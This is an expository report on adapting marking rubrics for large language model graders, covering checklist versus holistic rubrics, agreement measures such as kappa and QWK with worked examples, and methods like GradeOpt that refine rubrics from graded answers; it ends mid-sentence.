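# Writing and refining grading rubrics for AI graders

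## How a marking guide becomes a prompt, and how agreement is measured

A rubric is a written guide to which features of an answer earn which score. Schools, universities and examination boards use rubrics for essays, short explanations and other open answers, which have no answer key and which two competent people can score differently. Large language models, programs that produce text in response to written instructions, now do some of this marking too. This report calls a model used this way an AI grader and keeps the word "marker" for people. The simplest way to give an AI grader a rubric is to paste the text a teacher wrote for colleagues into its instructions.

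One question from American state tests gives students the procedure of an experiment with stone samples and vinegar, and asks them to name at least three further pieces of information someone would need to repeat it. *Investigating neural architectures for short answer scoring* (Riordan, Horbach and colleagues, 2017) reprints the guide for the top score of 3. To earn it, an answer must be "correct, complete, and appropriate", add elaboration or show signs of higher-order thinking, and contain no misconceptions, though it may contain minor errors.

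A rubric worded this way is holistic. It describes the overall quality expected at each score and doesn't mention details such as the vinegar. A checklist rubric splits the score into separate, observable items and has the grader judge each on its own. For this question, it might give one point each for asking how much vinegar went into each container, how big the containers were and how big the stones were, up to a maximum of three.

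The checklist and the holistic rubric differ in how they handle partial credit, the marks for an answer that is only partly right. One student asked for the materials, the container size, the amount of vinegar and the size of the stones, and got 3. Another listed the amount of vinegar, labels on the containers and a written conclusion, and got 1, presumably because only the amount of vinegar is missing from the procedure. Anybody can check that 1 by adding up the points on a checklist, but with the holistic rubric somebody has to decide how far short of excellent the answer falls.

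Research on assessment usually contrasts holistic rubrics with analytic ones. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) defines a holistic rubric as one that applies all criteria at once and an analytic rubric as one that applies them separately. A checklist is a strict kind of analytic rubric, but an analytic rubric can also ask for a score from 1 to 5 on "organization", which leaves as much to judgment as a holistic score does. Splitting a score can also change what it measures. Huynh and colleagues cite a set of essays with both kinds of rubric, where the analytic rubric scores spelling and other conventions that markers using the original holistic rubric must ignore.

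### How markers come to read a rubric alike

Before they start, markers often read the rubric, score sample essays and discuss where their scores differ to reach a shared understanding of the criteria, as Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*. If the answer from the student who wanted labels on the containers came up during this practice, the markers would argue about whether a label counts as missing information, settle it, and apply the decision to the next few hundred answers without having to write it into the rubric.

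Markers get part of this knowledge from sample answers. The holistic rubrics that Huynh and colleagues took from one essay collection each came with 10 to 18 example essays. When two markers still disagree, a third can decide. Chu, Shomer and colleagues (2024) obtained the final scores for their data this way in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*. Even so, earlier research found that even experienced assessors in one university department interpret the same criteria differently.

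An AI grader that receives only the written rubric gets none of the discussion, sample answers or rulings on borderline cases. It is like a newly hired marker with no training, who also needs fuller instructions. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which concrete examples improved accuracy specifically among people who lacked knowledge of the task. Unlike an AI grader, though, a new marker remembers the last answer and can stay consistent with it. An AI grader typically starts afresh with every answer, so its conclusion about labels on containers for one student doesn't affect how it grades the next unless someone puts the ruling into its instructions.

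### The parts of a grading prompt

The grading prompt is everything the AI grader receives: the question, the rubric, any reference answer, further instructions and the answer to be graded. Chu, Shomer and colleagues print a short one for a test taken by mathematics teachers. It starts with a description of the task, followed by the question, in which teachers look at a student's work and say what the student probably understands about the height of an object and the length of its shadow.

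The next part, the key concept, states what knowledge the question tests. Here, teachers should infer that the student may grasp a proportional relationship, but that the work leaves this unclear, because halving and doubling come naturally to students who have no idea of proportion. The rubric, which follows, gives 0 points to a response that does not address the key concept, 1 point for an accurate mention or an implicit understanding of it, and 2 for a clear and explicit analysis. Its weakness is that it does not define how implicit an understanding can be and still earn 1 point.

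Many prompts include a reference answer, a model solution for the grader to compare with the student's answer. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) supplied one for each programming question in two computing exams, along with grading guidelines and a breakdown of every item that could earn marks. Their prompts were about 22,000 characters long, and half to two thirds of that was reference material common to all students. Without the reference answer, one small Google model went from giving lower marks than the markers did to giving higher ones.

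Instructions can also set the order in which the AI grader works. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) compared giving the mark directly, scoring criterion by criterion, and choosing a degree class and then a mark within it.

The last parts of the prompt are the output format and the request for reasons. Chu, Shomer and colleagues demand a single integer, 0, 1 or 2, so that a program can extract the score, followed by the model's reasoning. A written rationale lets a person or another model see where the grader misread the rubric. Working through the answer step by step can also make the score more accurate, but only if the reasoning comes first. A language model writes from left to right, so if it follows this template, which puts the score first, the reasons it writes cannot have informed the score.

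### One refinement cycle, and why the graded answers are split

If the written rubric lacks what markers settle among themselves, one remedy is to recover it from a graded sample, a set of answers they have already scored. A refinement cycle consists of grading such a sample, comparing the scores with the markers' scores and revising the rubric. In the version that Harada and colleagues tested, a model scores ten essays with the current rubric and gives its reasons. It then receives its own scores and reasons beside the markers' scores, with a request for a better rubric. The new rubric replaces the old one only if it improves agreement with the markers on 100 other essays. A run consists of ten cycles. A teacher can do the same by hand with a spreadsheet.

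Revision can leave the original text unchanged. Chu, Shomer and colleagues keep the question, key concept and rubric as the experts wrote them, and edit only a list of added rules during the revision cycle. One of these rules gives 1 point for any accurate mention of proportionality, even without detailed analysis. It records the kind of decision about a borderline case that markers reach in discussion.

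This research often uses three public collections of graded answers. ASAP, from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, has over 21,000 essays on eight topics, which trained markers scored with holistic rubrics. ASAP-SAS, its short-answer counterpart and the source of the vinegar question, has ten science and English questions, with about 2,200 answers to each from American high-school students. Two markers scored the answers from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. TOEFL11, which Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues (2014) released as the *ETS Corpus of Non-Native Written English*, has 12,100 essays from an English test by speakers of 11 other languages, each scored low, medium or high.

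Researchers split such collections into three parts. A person or a model revises the rubric using the errors found on the training set. Researchers then use the validation set to choose between versions of the rubric, and leave the test set untouched until the end, when they use it to measure the final result.

A rubric's agreement with the markers can be measured fairly only on answers that were not used to write or choose the rubric. If someone tests thirty equally good versions on a modest sample, some will agree with the markers better than others by chance, and the winner's score will overstate its quality. Rules written to fit particular errors also inflate the score, since they may not work on other answers.

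How well this works depends on how many answers each set contains. *RubricWorld* (2026) divides the answers to the vinegar question into 1,170 for training, 252 for validation and 251 for testing, with every score from 0 to 3 well represented. Chu, Shomer and colleagues split theirs in the ratio 7:1:2, but had only 229 to 265 answers to each of their questions for teachers. Each validation set therefore held about 25 answers, so a single answer changed the accuracy by about four percentage points. Corsi and colleagues, who chose among 27 prompts for each model, used 153 assignments for choosing and 608 for testing. But all five Cambridge assignments with third-class marks fell into the test set by chance, so nobody could have tuned a prompt on weak work from that university.

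### Four measures of agreement

A confusion matrix counts the answers that received each combination of marker's score and AI grader's score. The one below covers 64 answers by mathematics teachers, scored 0 for absent, 1 for partial and 2 for complete understanding. It comes from *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, by Chu, Li and colleagues, which uses such matrices in CARO, a method that repairs a rubric one type of error at a time.

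| Markers' score | AI grader gave 0 | AI grader gave 1 | AI grader gave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 25 | 7 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 34 | 24 | 64 |

Write $C_{ij}$ for the number of answers with score $i$ from the markers and $j$ from the AI grader, $r_i$ and $c_j$ for the row and column totals, and $N$ for the number of answers. Accuracy is the share of exact matches, which lie on the diagonal:

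$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_{ii} = \frac{6+9+7}{64} = 0.34$$

Some of those matches would occur even if the AI grader handed out its scores at random. Cohen's kappa removes them. With $p_o$ for the accuracy and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i r_i c_i$$

The markers gave 38 of the 64 answers a 0 and the AI grader gave 6 a 0, so they would both give the same answer a 0 by chance about 38 × 6 / 64 = 3.6 times. They would agree by chance on a 1 about 19 × 34 / 64 = 10.1 times, and on a 2 about 7 × 24 / 64 = 2.6 times. The total is 16.3 chance matches in 64, or $p_e$ = 0.254, so kappa is (0.344 − 0.254) / (1 − 0.254) = 0.12. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

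Kappa counts every miss alike, whether the grader is one point out or two. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a version for ordered scores that weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,C_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{r_i c_j}{N}$$

The AI grader was off by one point on 25 + 10 = 35 answers and by two points on 7, so the upper sum is 35 × 1 + 7 × 4 = 63. By chance, 32.8 answers would be off by one point and 14.9 by two, so the lower sum is 32.8 × 1 + 14.9 × 4 = 92.4. QWK is 1 − 63 / 92.4 = 0.32.

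So one batch of grading yields 0.34, 0.12 and 0.32. The accuracy and the QWK are close only by coincidence. Kappa is low because 22 matches are not many more than the 16 that chance would give. QWK is higher because the AI grader made half as many two-point errors as chance would, though slightly more one-point errors. It gets credit for roughly preserving the order of the answers while placing most of them too high. None of the three numbers reveals that direction, but the table does: all 42 errors lie above the diagonal, so every one is over-marking. (CARO favours answers that the model finds hard when it fills a batch, so the matrix describes a difficult batch and probably understates the grader's average quality.)

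Accuracy alone can be very misleading when most answers have the same score. A grader that gave 0 to all 64 answers would have an accuracy of 0.59, well above the real grader's, but its kappa and QWK would both be 0. Something similar happened in tests by Chu, Shomer and colleagues. For one question, 180 of the 231 answers had the lowest score, and RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained on graded answers, had an accuracy of 0.79 but a kappa of 0.00.

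For long scales, such as marks out of 35 or 100, exact matches are too rare to be informative, and researchers often report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in points between the AI grader's score $\hat{y}_n$ and the markers' score $y_n$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_n - y_n|$$

MAE is easy to explain to a teacher, but it flatters a grader that keeps to the middle of the scale. The marks from Nottingham in the study by Corsi and colleagues had a standard deviation of 6.8 points out of 100. Anyone who gave every assignment there the average mark would therefore have an MAE of at most 6.8, and a QWK of 0. The danger is a practical one, since all three models in that study did squeeze marks towards the middle. Measures of rank order have the opposite blind spot. *LLM Judges as Raters*, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026)

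An audit of essay scoring compares two models whose scores correlated equally well with the markers' scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Correlation doesn't reflect that kind of severity or leniency, but MAE and QWK both do.

QWK values from different collections are not directly comparable either. Harada and colleagues attribute the generally high values on TOEFL11 to its coarse three-level scale.

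### Why disagreement between markers is the yardstick

These formulas do not define how much agreement is enough for an AI grader. Chu, Li and colleagues follow a common convention that a kappa above 0.6 is substantial agreement, but a fixed threshold does not adjust for how hard the answers are to mark. Most open answers have no true score apart from the scores competent markers give, and those scores differ. In UK degrees in psychology, the subject Corsi and colleagues studied, earlier research found correlations between first and second markers from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. It makes little sense to require an AI grader to agree with a marker more closely than a second marker does.

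AI graders are therefore usually judged by whether they agree with human markers about as closely as the markers agree with each other. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares people's reasoning about cases with that of language models, accepts an AI grader because it matched the markers' grades exactly 87.4% of the time, against 88.6% between markers. The same comparison was used to choose the grader's prompt from five candidates, so a little of the closeness may be luck. Habibullah and colleagues make the equivalent comparison using MAE, and their benchmark is the difference of 2.61 points out of 35 between two markers on one exam.

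That bar is lower than it looks, as Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge, because they compare the AI grader with the average of the two markers, and averaging cancels part of each marker's error. If markers' errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, a third marker as accurate as the first two would be about 13% closer to their average than they are to each other. An AI grader that is only slightly closer to the average than the markers are to each other may therefore be no better than an ordinary marker, or even a little worse.

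The human agreement used as a benchmark also has to be measured on the same answers the AI grades. Corsi and colleagues had only one agreed mark for each assignment and took their range for human agreement from older studies. That range, 0.47 to 0.93, is so wide that it excludes very little. Markers' difficulties also don't reliably show where an AI grader will struggle. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results on the ten ASAP-SAS questions and found no statistical effect of how hard a question was for markers on how well language models scored it. Some of the questions on which markers agreed most easily were among the hardest for the models.

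## The case for rewriting rubrics as explicit checklists

Human markers learn much of what a rubric means from practice, discussion and rulings on borderline answers. An AI grader doesn't have that experience, so one remedy is to write the knowledge down before grading starts. On this view, an AI grader is reliable when every mark depends on something visible in the answer, such as a formula, a named object or a final value. The rubric writer decides in advance what earns each mark, and the model only checks whether the answer contains it.

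A model that gives a mark out of 8 directly has to find the relevant parts of the answer, judge each one, weigh them and add up the marks. With a checklist, people set the weights once for the whole class and a program does the sum. Wrong marks are also easier to trace, because a teacher can see which check went wrong and reword it.

AI graders can do very badly with rubrics that nobody has rewritten for them. Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, gave ChatGPT 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course along with the rubrics its human marker used. ChatGPT's scores averaged 1.34 points out of 10 below the marker's, and Cohen's kappa was slightly negative. Agreement was highest on checklist items, such as one mark for each of four ways to give a patient oxygen. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the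 variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from graders, was 0.20 on those items and 0.05 on items that asked how well the evidence supported a treatment. But 0.20 is still poor, and a list of treatments is easier to mark than an argument about evidence, whatever the rubric looks like.

Yes/no verdicts seem to help too. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models graded research reports written by other AI systems. Their agreement with human graders was about 20 points higher when they could only answer yes or no than when they could also give partial credit. Part of that gap is due to chance, because two graders who guess at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cites work in which breaking rating scales into yes/no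 checks improved agreement between raters.

### Rewriting one item step by step

Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, rewrote the rubrics for a Belgian engineering entrance exam in mathematics. The instructors had written them as short reminders for each other. One question, worth 8 points, asks for all real solutions of

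$$\sin^2(4x) + \cos^4(2x) = 1$$

The rewriting starts with a list of what a full answer contains. Here, a student replaces $\sin(4x)$ with $2\sin(2x)\cos(2x)$ and factorises the result into

$$\sin^2(2x)\,[3\cos^2(2x) - 1] = 0$$

Either factor can be zero, so the student solves two cases. They then collect the solutions in one set and state that $k$, which counts the repetitions, is an integer.

Next, the rubric writer splits this list into checks that a grader can judge separately, and gives each a point value.

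| Check | What the answer must show | Points |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The double-angle formula, substituted into the equation | 2 |
| C2 | The factorised equation, or a valid equivalent | 2 |
| C3 | Case 1 solved: $x = k\pi/2$ | 1.5 |
| C4 | Case 2 solved, with both signs: $x = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\arccos(\sqrt{3}/3) + k\pi/2$ | 2 |
| C5 | The complete solution set, with $k$ an integer | 0.5 |

Ideally, each check covers one requirement. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* that models sometimes passed a solution that contained only some of the required elements. C4 carries that risk because it requires both signs and correct division by 2.

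Each check also needs a cap. In this question, each check's point value is its cap, and the five values add up to 8. Caps matter more when students can list as many things as they like. The checklist for the vinegar experiment stops at three points, so a student who names ten missing details earns nothing for the other seven.

The rubric then lists the accepted variants. C2 allows a student to write $u = \cos^2(2x)$ and get the quadratic $3u^2 - 4u + 1 = 0$, which has the same solutions. General instructions tell the model to accept other equivalent methods, ignore crossed-out work, and fail the check for that case if a student makes the common error of forgetting to divide the period by 2. Even when a rubric states a variant, the model may not recognise it. In one question that Levine and colleagues tested, the rubric accepted either a vector or its negative. Two models matched the markers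 on 95% and 96% of the rubric items, but GPT-5.1 matched them on only 87%, partly because it sometimes missed that an answer was a valid negative.

The last step defines how the checks make a score. With $w_i$ for the points of check $i$, and $v_i$ equal to 1 if the answer passes it and 0 if not,

$$S = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The model writes its reasons, then returns true or false for each check, and ordinary software calculates $S$. Some instructors had mixed points with deductions. Schaus and Ronval converted everything to points earned so that a student who passes every check gets exactly full marks.

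In an invented example, an answer omits the negative root in case 2, passes every check except C4, and gets 6 out of 8. The student had reached $\cos^2(2x) = 1/3$ and found one of the two roots, but this earns nothing under C4. A teacher who thinks this partial work deserves a point has to split the check. The checks also aren't fully independent. A student who forgets to halve the period in both cases loses C3 and C4, or 3.5 points, for a single misunderstanding.

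Before grading all 1,752 exam papers, Schaus and Ronval tested the wording on at most four or five papers per question. Scores from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash correlated with the markers' at 0.92 to 0.97 in the four subjects, with a mean absolute error of 4.7% to 7.1% of the scale. They also had the model grade the geometry papers four times, and any two runs agreed on 98.4% of the checks. The least stable checks were for a written proof, where the model had to decide whether an argument was sufficient.

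These are good results, but Schaus and Ronval did not have a model grade the same papers with the instructors' original rubrics, so it's unclear how much the rewriting contributed. The choice of model clearly mattered, since with the same checklists the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash over-marked the calculus exam by an average of 4.85 points out of 50. It tended to pass steps because the formulas looked right. Even when a checklist item requires a step to be visible in the answer, the model still has to judge whether that step is correct.

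### Two rubrics for one physics problem

In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) tried both kinds of rubric on 20 handwritten answers to a physics exam problem. Students had to work out when a stone thrown from a library roof lands, its velocity at that moment, and whether it lands in a nearby pool. Tang and colleagues chose strong, middling and weak answers and divided them into two sets of ten. Four experienced instructors wrote both rubrics and scored the answers independently after practising together on other answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored images of the same answers.

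The rubric for the first ten answers had six skills, each scored from 0 to 3 across the whole answer. A student who chose suitable equations for some parts of the problem but not others got 2 for that skill. The checklist for the other ten gave points part by part, up to 20 in total. In part (b), students could earn up to 3 points for splitting the velocity into components and finding its size and direction. Writing the horizontal component again in part (c) earned no extra points.

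The table gives the ICCs for both rounds. The GPT-4o checklist figures come from prompts without an example answer and cover four temperature settings, which control how random the model's output is.

| Answers | Graders | Six skills, 0–3 | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Instructors | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| All ten | Instructors and GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Very strong or very weak | Instructors | 0.92 | 0.94 |
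| Very strong or very weak | Instructors and GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.89–0.93 |
| Mid-level | Instructors | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Mid-level | Instructors and GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.77–0.90 |

(Tang and colleagues describe these as ICCs for the average of all the graders. Recalculating them from the published first-round scores gives 0.88 and 0.89 for a single grader and about 0.97 for the average, so the table seems to show the stricter measure.)

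The rise in ICC on mid-level answers, from 0.28 to 0.89, is weaker evidence for the checklist than it looks, because an ICC depends on how much the answers differ from each other as well as on how much the graders disagree. The first round had only three mid-level answers, with average scores of 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25 out of 18. The instructors disagreed slightly more on these than on the other seven answers (a typical standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 1.7), but the ICC was so low mainly because the three answers had such similar average scores. In the second round, only one answer averaged between 7 and 16 out of 20, so the mid-level group must have included answers outside that range, and a wider spread raises an ICC under any rubric.

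In the published scores from the first round, GPT-4o was on average 1.4 points out of 18 away from the instructors' mean. In the second round, at the same temperature and again without an example, it was 1.4 points out of 20 away, even though that figure averages four runs for each answer. The typical standard deviation among the instructors fell from 1.8 points to 1.4. So in the checklist round, agreement improved more clearly among the instructors than between them and the AI grader.

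When the prompt had no example, changing the temperature made little difference to overall agreement. Adding an example, an answer with full marks and the four instructors' scores for it, made agreement much worse. The ICC for mid-level answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one answer an average of 14.5. GPT-4o gave it between 9.25 and 13 without the example, and between 3 and 6 with it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the perfect example pushed the model to look for complete correctness. That would explain the harsh scores, but not why GPT-4o gave between 12.5 and 15.75 to another answer that the instructors scored at 6.75 on average. Tang and colleagues recommend using examples from several performance levels.

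Algebra and arithmetic remained hard to score even with the checklist. The ICC was 0.60 among the instructors and 0.43 to 0.46 with GPT-4o included. The rubric has no rule for scoring a student who calculates correctly with a wrong number from an earlier step, so even a seemingly observable item like "Numerical calculations correct?" is open to interpretation.

Each round used a tiny sample of ten answers. The two rounds also used different answers, so the second set may have been easier to score, and the instructors had more practice by then. The data also contain at least one error, an instructor's score of 20 on the 18-point rubric. A better test would score the same answers with both rubrics. The study gives modest support to the idea that checklists help people agree, and very little to the idea that they bring an AI grader's scores closer to people's.

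### Finding the evidence before giving the score

A checklist can also guide grading without changing the official rubric. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses two model calls for each answer. The first extracts the evidence the rubric requires and puts it in a fixed format. The second scores the answer using the extracted evidence, the rubric and the original answer.

One of their questions, from the same collection as the vinegar experiment, asks which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. A valid conclusion with two improvements earns 3 points. A conclusion with one improvement, or two improvements without a conclusion, earns 2. A conclusion or one improvement alone earns 1. One student concluded that plastic B stretched most, and suggested stating the type of plastic and how much weight hung from each clamp. The first call recorded a valid conclusion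 and one improvement, the weight, and the second call gave 2 points. A teacher who thinks the type of plastic should count can see that the student lost a point because the first call didn't record it as an improvement.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a single direct call on 6,656 answers to three short questions and one essay task, using GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. QWK rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task and fell in 3. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.54 to 0.63 on an English question and from 0.25 to 0.34 on the essays, which is still weak agreement. (The paper's text also claims a gain in accuracy for GPT-4o on the essays, but its results table shows a small drop, from 0.280 to 0.269.)

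The gains were smallest on the biology question, whose rubric was already closest to a checklist because it essentially asks the grader to count key elements. QWK rose there for GPT-4o, but fell from 0.70 to 0.66 for the larger Llama model and from 0.09 to 0.06 for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to benefit and that mistakes in the first call carried over into the score. In a sample of answers to the plastics question, the first call matched human annotators 90% of the time on whether there was a valid conclusion, but got the exact number of design improvements right only 72% of the time.

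### Weights, and answers that a grader cannot assess

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents free software that takes the separation further, using one model call for each criterion to stop a good impression on one from affecting the next. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) offers some evidence for this approach, finding that agreement with human scores tended to be higher when models judged each criterion separately.

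Each criterion in Autorubric has a weight, which can be negative for errors. The software adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divides by the total of the positive weights, and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A model can also reply that it cannot assess a criterion, for example because part of the answer is missing or garbled. The user decides in advance whether the software then leaves the criterion out, gives no points for it, gives a set fraction, or treats it as failed. Suppose a scan cuts off case 2 of the trigonometry answer, and the student passes the other four checks. The default is to leave C4 out, which gives a score of 6 out of 6, or 100%. With no points for C4 the score is 75%, and with half credit it is 87.5%. The default makes sense when a technical fault hides the work, but in an exam it could reward a student for writing illegibly.

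Rao and Callison-Burch tested the software on RiceChem, which contains 1,240 answers to four university chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had marked the answers against 27 yes/no criteria. On the held-out answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of the assistants' decisions without examples and 80.7% with five examples, which were balanced between criteria met and not met. The physics study had used a single perfect answer instead. An older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on the graded answers reached 86.8%, so explicit criteria did not make up for the lack of training on graded answers.

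Agreement also varied widely between criteria, which the average doesn't show. In a separate run, kappa was 0.93 for whether a student said that an electron feels a higher core charge. For whether the student "partially explains" the link between potential energy and ionization energy, it was −0.39, and the model agreed with the markers on only 5 of 32 answers. Another criterion gave more points for a full explanation, and the markers apparently ticked "partially" only when "fully" didn't apply. A model that sees one criterion at a time can't apply that rule, so the dependence between the two criteria should have been caught when the rubric was rewritten.

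### Qualities that cannot be counted

The main objection to checklists is that some qualities, such as how original an essay is or how critical a stance the student takes, are matters of degree that no single sentence can establish. A rubric writer may then replace the quality with an observable sign of it, such as "mentions a counterargument", even though a weak essay can meet that criterion and a brilliant one can fail it.

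Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, show how this can distort a total. Three readers scored 6 essays by Korean students and 24 by language models on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher. All 72 of their spelling ratings were the maximum, so spelling could not distinguish one model's essay from another. The students had the highest or joint highest averages on creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed only weakly. With so few essays, the size of the gap means little, but the pattern is awkward for checklists because the qualities that set the students' writing apart were not the easiest to verify.

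In mathematics, checks based on the standard solution can miss an unusual method that also works, and no list of alternatives will cover every valid method. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) tries to solve this by grading each answer twice, once with fixed point-by-point checks and once with a more flexible rubric, and keeping the higher score. This protects students who use unusual methods, but it also keeps any excess marks given under either rubric.

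Defenders of checklists can reply that a rubric can use yes/no items for what is countable and still score originality or clarity on short scales, with every level described. Autorubric allows this mixture. Rao and Callison-Burch tested it on 100 chatbot conversations, where Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, 87% of the time. On four criteria with graded scales, such as naturalness and helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The reference labels also came from a language model, so these results are weak evidence of agreement with teachers.

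Scoring these criteria separately shows disagreement that a total would hide, though it does not make the criteria easier to grade. Park and Han could see where their readers disagreed only because the rubric scored creativity and spelling separately. With this breakdown, a teacher can let the AI grader score the countable items and read the essays personally for the rest.

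## The case for learning the rubric from graded answers

Whoever writes a checklist has to guess how a model will misread it. In the chemistry test, no one could have told from the words "partially explains" that a model would apply them differently from the teaching assistants. Researchers found the problem only by comparing the two sets of decisions. Another way to fit a rubric to an AI grader is to start from such comparisons and run refinement cycles, in which a person or another model writes rules to remove the differences.

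One good reason to learn a rubric from graded answers is that the scores reflect rulings that markers made in discussion and never wrote down. If the markers decided not to count labels on containers, no answer got a point for one, and anyone who compares enough answers can work out the ruling. Misreadings also differ from model to model. A subject expert knows what students tend to get wrong, but has no special insight into whether a particular model will accept a vague remark as an "accurate mention" of the key concept. People can also test a new rule on other graded answers before they rely on it, whereas they can judge an untried checklist item only by how plausible it seems.

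*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* distinguishes deductive methods, which derive criteria from the task, from inductive ones, which draw them from samples. The checklist for the trigonometry question was deductive because its writers started from what a full solution contains, whereas an inductive rubric starts from what markers rewarded.

### Improving a prompt from its errors

The technique comes from prompt optimisation, in which programs search for the instructions that get the best results from a language model without changing the model. GradeOpt, the first of the rubric systems below, builds on a version known in later papers as APO. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*.

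The title refers to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. For each number inside the network, it calculates whether raising or lowering that number would reduce the error, changes the number slightly in that direction, and repeats. Nobody can calculate such a direction for a sentence, so Pryzant and colleagues have a language model write a criticism of the prompt instead.

In each round, the program runs the current prompt on 64 examples with known answers. A model receives the mistakes in groups of four and lists ways the prompt could have caused them. It then edits the prompt to fix each fault and writes two paraphrases of every edit. The program tests a selection of these candidates and carries the best four into the next round, a method called beam search. Because it keeps four, an edit that looks slightly worse at first can still lead to a better prompt later.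 In three of the tasks that Pryzant and colleagues tried, beam search gave final scores 0.03 to 0.04 higher than keeping only the best prompt each round.

Testing every candidate on every example would take too many model calls. One way to save calls is to give the next test to the candidate $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is its estimated score so far, $N(p)$ the number of examples it has had, $t$ the number of the current step and $c$ a constant. The square root is large for prompts with few tests, so the program spends its calls on candidates that look good or that it knows little about.

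Pryzant and colleagues tried the method on four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and sarcasm, and improved on the original prompts by 15.3% on average. Grading short answers is a similar task, because the model has to sort texts into a few categories, and the people who defined those categories never fully described where one ends and the next begins.

Learning the rubric may also work with only a few hundred graded answers. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself by rewarding its better attempts. It often takes tens of thousands of attempts because each one yields only a number. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a written record of an attempt contains far more information, since another model can read it and see which step went wrong. Across six tasks, none of them grading, its prompt optimiser beat a standard reinforcement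 learning method by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The optimiser also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example. This helps preserve rules that are useful only for a rare kind of answer.

### GradeOpt adds rules to the experts' text

Chu, Shomer and colleagues brought the idea to short-answer grading with GradeOpt, which they posted in October 2024 and published at an education conference in 2025. It uses GPT-4o in three roles. The grader scores answers and gives reasons. The reflector reads the answers the grader misgraded, explains each mistake and suggests a rule of one to three sentences to prevent it. The refiner incorporates the suggestions into the list of adaptation rules.

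In the question about shadows, one teacher wrote that the proportions are equal because the situations have the same time and angle of the sun. The markers gave this 2 points, but the grader gave it 1 because the answer cited no specific evidence from the student's work. The reflector explained that the answer names the conditions under which the proportional relationship holds. So the refiner added a rule that gives 2 points to answers that explain equal proportions and mention such conditions, even if they cite no evidence from the student's work. It attached the teacher's answer as an example.

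The refiner can add, change or delete these rules, but the experts' text stays fixed, because Chu, Shomer and colleagues fear that even small changes could distort its scoring logic. Keeping the rules separate also lets a teacher read them on their own. But the rules can still change the standard that the experts' text sets. The rubric reserves 2 points for a "clear and explicit analysis", and the new rule describes what may count as one. The reflector also had to guess why the markers gave 2 points, because it was given their score but not their reasons.

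*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that infers a rubric from experts' margin comments, has a model predict the comments an expert would make, and revises the rubric where the predictions differ from the real comments. The learned rubrics improved the predictions, though another language model judged how well the predictions matched the real comments. Teachers who already write comments could find them a richer source for a rubric than scores.

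GradeOpt runs one loop inside another. The outer loop draws and grades 64 answers. The inner loop gives the reflector eight of the errors at a time, has the refiner write new versions of the rules, tests these on the validation set and keeps the four with the highest kappa. The outer loop runs up to five times, with up to three inner rounds each time. The program stops early when the scores no longer improve, to limit overfitting.

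A model rarely finds the right wording for a difficult distinction at the first attempt, so similar errors need to come up several rounds in a row. GradeOpt therefore fills half of each batch with answers that resemble the grader's most confident mistakes, and draws the rest at random. It measures confidence by the probabilities $P$ that the model assigns to the possible scores. With $y$ for the markers' score and $\hat{y}$ for any other, the paper defines "misconfidence" as

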